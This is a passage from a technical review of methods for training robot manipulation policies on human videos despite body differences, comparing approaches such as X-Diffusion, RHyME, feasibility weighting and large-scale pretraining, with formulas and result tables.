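When the robot data came from three environments per task, adding the human videos raised average success with new objects and backgrounds from 12% to 42%. With ten environments, success rose from 54% to 66%, but the policy trained only on robot data was slightly better at stacking bowls and at turning a mug upright. The table compares versions trained on three environments, with about 60 trials per task.

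| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Robot data only | 12% |
| Human videos, image compressed into one vector | 15% |
| The same, plus a loss that aligns the two bodies (EgoBridge) | 17% |
| Human videos, action networks shared between bodies | 18% |
| EgoDex recordings in place of the cooking videos | 19% |
| Cooking videos, hand positions estimated from one camera | 25% |
| Full method | 42% |

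Separate action networks more than doubled the success rate, which is the most direct support for the argument. EgoBridge's result is weaker evidence against alignment, because its training loss needs the compressed image. EgoBridge did slightly better than the other policy that compresses the image.

Some of the difficulty also comes from errors in measuring the hands. When the researchers added noise matching the errors of a single-camera estimator, success on two tasks fell from 48% to 20%. A policy trained on noisy hand positions can fail even if the robot could have followed the real motion.

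### Scoring how closely a robot can follow

One can choose which human motions to learn from instead of giving each body its own weights. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints that puts a book on a partly filled shelf. In some demonstrations the arm moves around the books already there, and in others it passes over them. An arm with three joints can only pass over them. If it follows the demonstrations that go around as closely as it can, it may crash into the books.

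Their method first has the robot practise following all the demonstrations by reinforcement learning. With $s_t$ for the robot's state at step $t$ and $s_t^d$ for the demonstrator's, the distance that remains after practice is

$$D(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \|s_t - s_t^d\| .$$

This is like a residual distance for a whole path instead of a single goal. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later steps count less, because a robot that leaves the path early tends to be further off at every step after that. The demonstration's weight in training is

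$$w(\xi) = e^{-(D(\xi) - D_{\min})/\sigma} ,$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the smallest distance for any demonstration and $\sigma$ sets how strict the weighting is. If three demonstrations have remaining distances of 0, 1 and 3 and $\sigma$ is 1, they supply about 70%, 26% and 4% of the training samples.

Subtracting $D_{\min}$ gives the best demonstration a weight of 1 even if the robot can't follow it. The weights therefore rank the demonstrations but don't show whether the robot can follow any of them. Similarly, a planner given an impossible goal picks the nearest reachable state without indicating that the goal is impossible.

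Cao and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm and in four simulated environments, where the demonstrators differed from the learner in joint limits, friction, joint force or gravity. Policies trained with the weights earned more reward than those from earlier methods. But the method assumes that both bodies have the same state variables, which is true of a person and a gripper only if the state describes just the objects. It also requires the robot to practice before the actual training starts. The action-support density in Co-World Model does not need that practice, but it measures only how common an action is.

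### Keeping the coarse part of a motion

A human demonstration can show where an object should go even if it uses a grasp the robot cannot make. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep that information. It builds on diffusion policies, which are trained to recover recorded actions from versions with random noise added. To produce an action, the policy starts with pure noise and removes it in steps. The early steps determine the broad course of the movement, and the later steps determine the details.

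The researchers retarget the human hand's motion to the gripper, then train a classifier to tell human actions from robot actions at every noise level. If $c(k, A^k, s)$ is the classifier's probability that action sequence $A$ came from a robot, after $k$ steps of noise in state $s$, then the human sequence contributes to training only from step

$$k^\star(A) = \min\{k : c(k, A^k, s) \ge 0.5\} .$$

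Adding noise hides fine details of a motion, such as how a person holds a pan, but keeps coarse ones, such as where they take it. Suppose a person and a robot grasp a pan at points 4 cm apart. With 1 cm of noise, the best possible classifier can tell whether the person or the robot made the grasp 98% of the time, but with 10 cm of noise it is right only 58% of the time. With the same 10 cm of noise, it can still distinguish two destinations 40 cm apart 98% of the time.

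Pace and colleagues collected five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones for each of five tasks on a real Franka arm. When they replayed the human demonstrations on the robot, about half failed. A policy trained on all the data sometimes tried to copy impossible motions, such as grasping a plate from the side. Removing the failed demonstrations by hand improved the results. X-Diffusion did better still on every task and needed no manual filtering. On average, its success rate was 16% higher than that of the alternatives. Each task had only ten trials, so the differences on single tasks are uncertain.

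The classifier recognises motions that differ from the robot's demonstrations, even if the robot can make them. With only five robot demonstrations to learn from, it may treat a feasible grasp as human because the robot never used it in those demonstrations. The policy then learns only the coarse part of a motion it could have copied exactly.

### Two hands against one arm

A person may move a kettle with one hand while switching on a light with the other, but a robot with a single arm has to do one after the other. Adding noise can hide the details of a grasp, but it can't turn two simultaneous actions into a sequence. *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024) presents RHyME, which trains a robot to follow a single human video despite such differences.

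RHyME has no matched pairs of human and robot videos, so it makes its own. It cuts each robot recording into short pieces, finds the most similar human clip for each, and joins the clips into an artificial human demonstration. The policy then learns to produce the robot's recorded actions when given either the robot video or the artificial human one. Because every action the policy learns comes from the robot, it never has to copy a human movement.

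The difficulty is finding the right clips. Let $C_{ij}$ be the cosine distance between the embeddings of robot frame $i$ and human frame $j$. RHyME compares whole clips by optimal transport, as Tian and colleagues did. With $M_{ij}$ for the share of robot frame $i$ that goes to human frame $j$, the distance between two clips is

$$d = \min_M \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} M_{ij} .$$

Suppose a frame showing only the kettle task has embedding (1, 0), one showing only the light switch task has (0, 1), and one showing both has (0.71, 0.71). The robot does one task after the other. The table gives the robot's distance to each of three possible human clips.

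| Human clip | Distance from the robot's clip |
|---|---|
| Both tasks at once | 0.29 |
| Kettle only | 0.50 |
| Light switch only | 0.50 |

The clip with both tasks ranks first, although none of its frames looks like any of the robot's. Cycle-consistency, the frame-matching method that XIRL uses, may score this correct match as a bad one. It goes from the robot's kettle frame to a human frame that shows both tasks. The robot's kettle and light frames are equally close to that human frame, so the method may return to the wrong task.

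Kedia and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where each video showed several tasks for the robot to complete. They replaced the robot's image with a moving sphere so that the demonstrator looked different from the robot, then changed how it performed the tasks. When the sphere did two tasks at once, RHyME completed 53% of the tasks shown. XSkill, an earlier method that relies on similar-looking frames having similar embeddings, completed 1%.

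RHyME and XSkill also ran on a real Franka arm, guided by videos of people, after training on 40 robot recordings and about 15 minutes of human video. On new combinations of tasks, RHyME completed 67% of the tasks and XSkill 33%. With XSkill, the arm never tried to use the light switch when a human video showed that task, because the human and robot embeddings for it were too far apart.

RHyME can combine familiar tasks in new ways, but the human and robot data must both already contain each task, so RHyME would have nothing to retrieve for a photo of an unfamiliar one. The robot data must also show how to get from one task to the next.

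### Rewarding the object's path

Another approach lets the robot work out its own movements. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes the path of an object from one human video and trains a robot in simulation to move the object along it. The camera also records depth, and the researchers scan the object and the room to build the simulation.

At each step, the reward compares the object's current pose $T_t$ with its pose $T_t^g$ in the video, using three points $k_i$ fixed to the object:

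$$r_t = \exp\left(-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{3} \|T_t k_i - T_t^g k_i\|\right) .$$

Comparing three points captures rotation as well as position. The human hand is used only to set the robot hand's starting pose in each practice run, not to compute the reward. That starting pose is retargeted from the person's pose just before the object moved.

The robot was a KUKA arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand. In seven real tasks with ten trials each, the trained policies outperformed direct replay of the retargeted motion by 67%, replay adjusted for the object's starting position by 55%, and an imitation policy trained on 30 adjusted copies of the demonstration by 68%.

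The hardest task was putting a plate in a dish rack. The plate was too large to grasp while it lay flat, so the person first tilted it up against a wall. The robot did the same, but with a different grip. The person lifted the plate with the ring and little fingers, while the robot tilted it with its ring finger and then clamped it between its middle and index fingers.

Lum and colleagues used the plate task to test parts of the method in simulation.

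| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward only closeness to the final pose | Tries to lift the plate directly and gets stuck |
| Reward a straight path to the final pose | Gets stuck in the same way |
| Reward a few poses along the real path | Learns the task, but more slowly and with jerky movements |
| Also reward copying the person's fingertips | Learns more slowly and ends up no better |
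| Start with the hand above the plate, or 20 cm further away | Much lower reward |

In the first row, the reward depended only on the final pose, not on a human body, yet the robot still failed because it had to move the plate away from the goal before it could lift it. Removing the hand from a goal image therefore doesn't show the robot the steps in between. Co-World Model had the same problem when its planner received only the final arrangement of the objects.

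The last row shows that the person's hand can be a useful guide even when copying its whole motion is not useful. A hand near the edge of the plate suggests where to begin, and the robot can then move differently from the person.

This method still assumes that the robot can move the object along the person's path. A gripper that must slide a book over the edge of a table before lifting it would lose reward during the slide, and the simulation ends an attempt when the object strays too far from that path. The method also needs a rigid object and new training for every task.

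Policies that learn by imitation have more trouble when they must reach the same goal by different means. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave robots human videos and changed the robot's scene in stages. After training on ten demonstrations per task, four policies averaged 42% success in the original scene, 42% when the objects had moved and 39% with different objects of the same kind. Success fell to 29% when the robot had to use another kind of object, such as a tap instead of a teapot to fill a cup. The benchmark keeps the difference between the human and robot bodies roughly constant, so it doesn't show how much a change of body would add to the difficulty.

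### Align the bodies or keep them apart

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence make the strongest case for sharing one network in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They treated people as one more kind of robot. They trained π0.5, a successor to π0, further on equal parts human and robot data, with the same objectives for both and no loss that forces their embeddings together. In each of four tests, only the human recordings showed the new room, objects or rule.

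| Test | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy spices in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The gains depended on the policy's pretraining. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with policies pretrained on different shares of their robot data. Human recordings didn't help when pretraining covered none or a quarter of the data's variety. The benefit became clear at three quarters and was largest when pretraining also included other kinds of robot. Plots of the embeddings showed human and robot data in separate groups without pretraining, and increasingly mixed as pretraining became more varied. The researchers expect the benefit to keep growing.

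However, the people in these recordings moved like a remotely controlled robot as they repeated each task, and kept their hands in view, because the researchers wanted to limit the differences to appearance and kinematics. The researchers also left out how far the hand was open, so the policy learned to control its gripper from robot data alone. The results are good evidence that scale can bridge differences in appearance, but they provide little evidence about motions the robot can't follow.

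The study by Li and colleagues has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its human videos show natural motion, but its policy had no large-scale robot pretraining. The policy failed with shared action networks, which is compatible with the Physical Intelligence results, where human data also didn't help policies with little pretraining. Nobody has compared shared and separate action networks on natural human motion after large-scale robot pretraining.

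The two camps also overlap in practice. Li and colleagues separate the bodies, but first they retarget the hand to the gripper's coordinates and adjust the cameras so that objects have similar sizes in both sets of images. When the sizes differed greatly, the human videos no longer helped.

The newest evidence on whether more human data helps is mixed. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours, including everyday video. They converted all motions to the same description of wrists and fingertips. More human data reduced errors in predicting the robot's wrist position by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and robot, but did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or finger pose.

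This roughly fits the idea that people and robots reach for things in similar ways but hold them differently. Yuan and colleagues add that errors in the estimated hand poses may hide small finger movements, so the result doesn't prove that differences in what the bodies can do are the cause. In simulated tasks, the full human collection raised success from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. These gains are 13 and 14 more successes, respectively, in 240 trials per model.

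As human data increased, the features of human and robot images moved closer together in the model that outputs only actions, but not in the model that also predicts future video. Yuan and colleagues suggest that predicting video may require a network to keep the difference between a hand and a gripper, while a network predicting actions in a shared format can discard it.

Latent planners also predict what the camera will see, though as embeddings instead of pixels. If the explanation is right, adding human video to a world model's training may not make its representations of the human and robot bodies more similar, even though it does in an action-only policy. In a system like V-JEPA 2-AC, training the predictor on more human video could not change the embedding of a goal photo with a hand in it, because the encoder is frozen.

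Other policy results apply only partly to planners. A planner that searches over its robot's own commands can't output a side grasp that only a person can make, so it doesn't need X-Diffusion's protection against copying one. But if the goal image shows that grasp, the planner still tries to match it, and can leave the object short of its destination to match the body in the image more closely. Separate action networks would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the distance to the goal that the planner minimizes.
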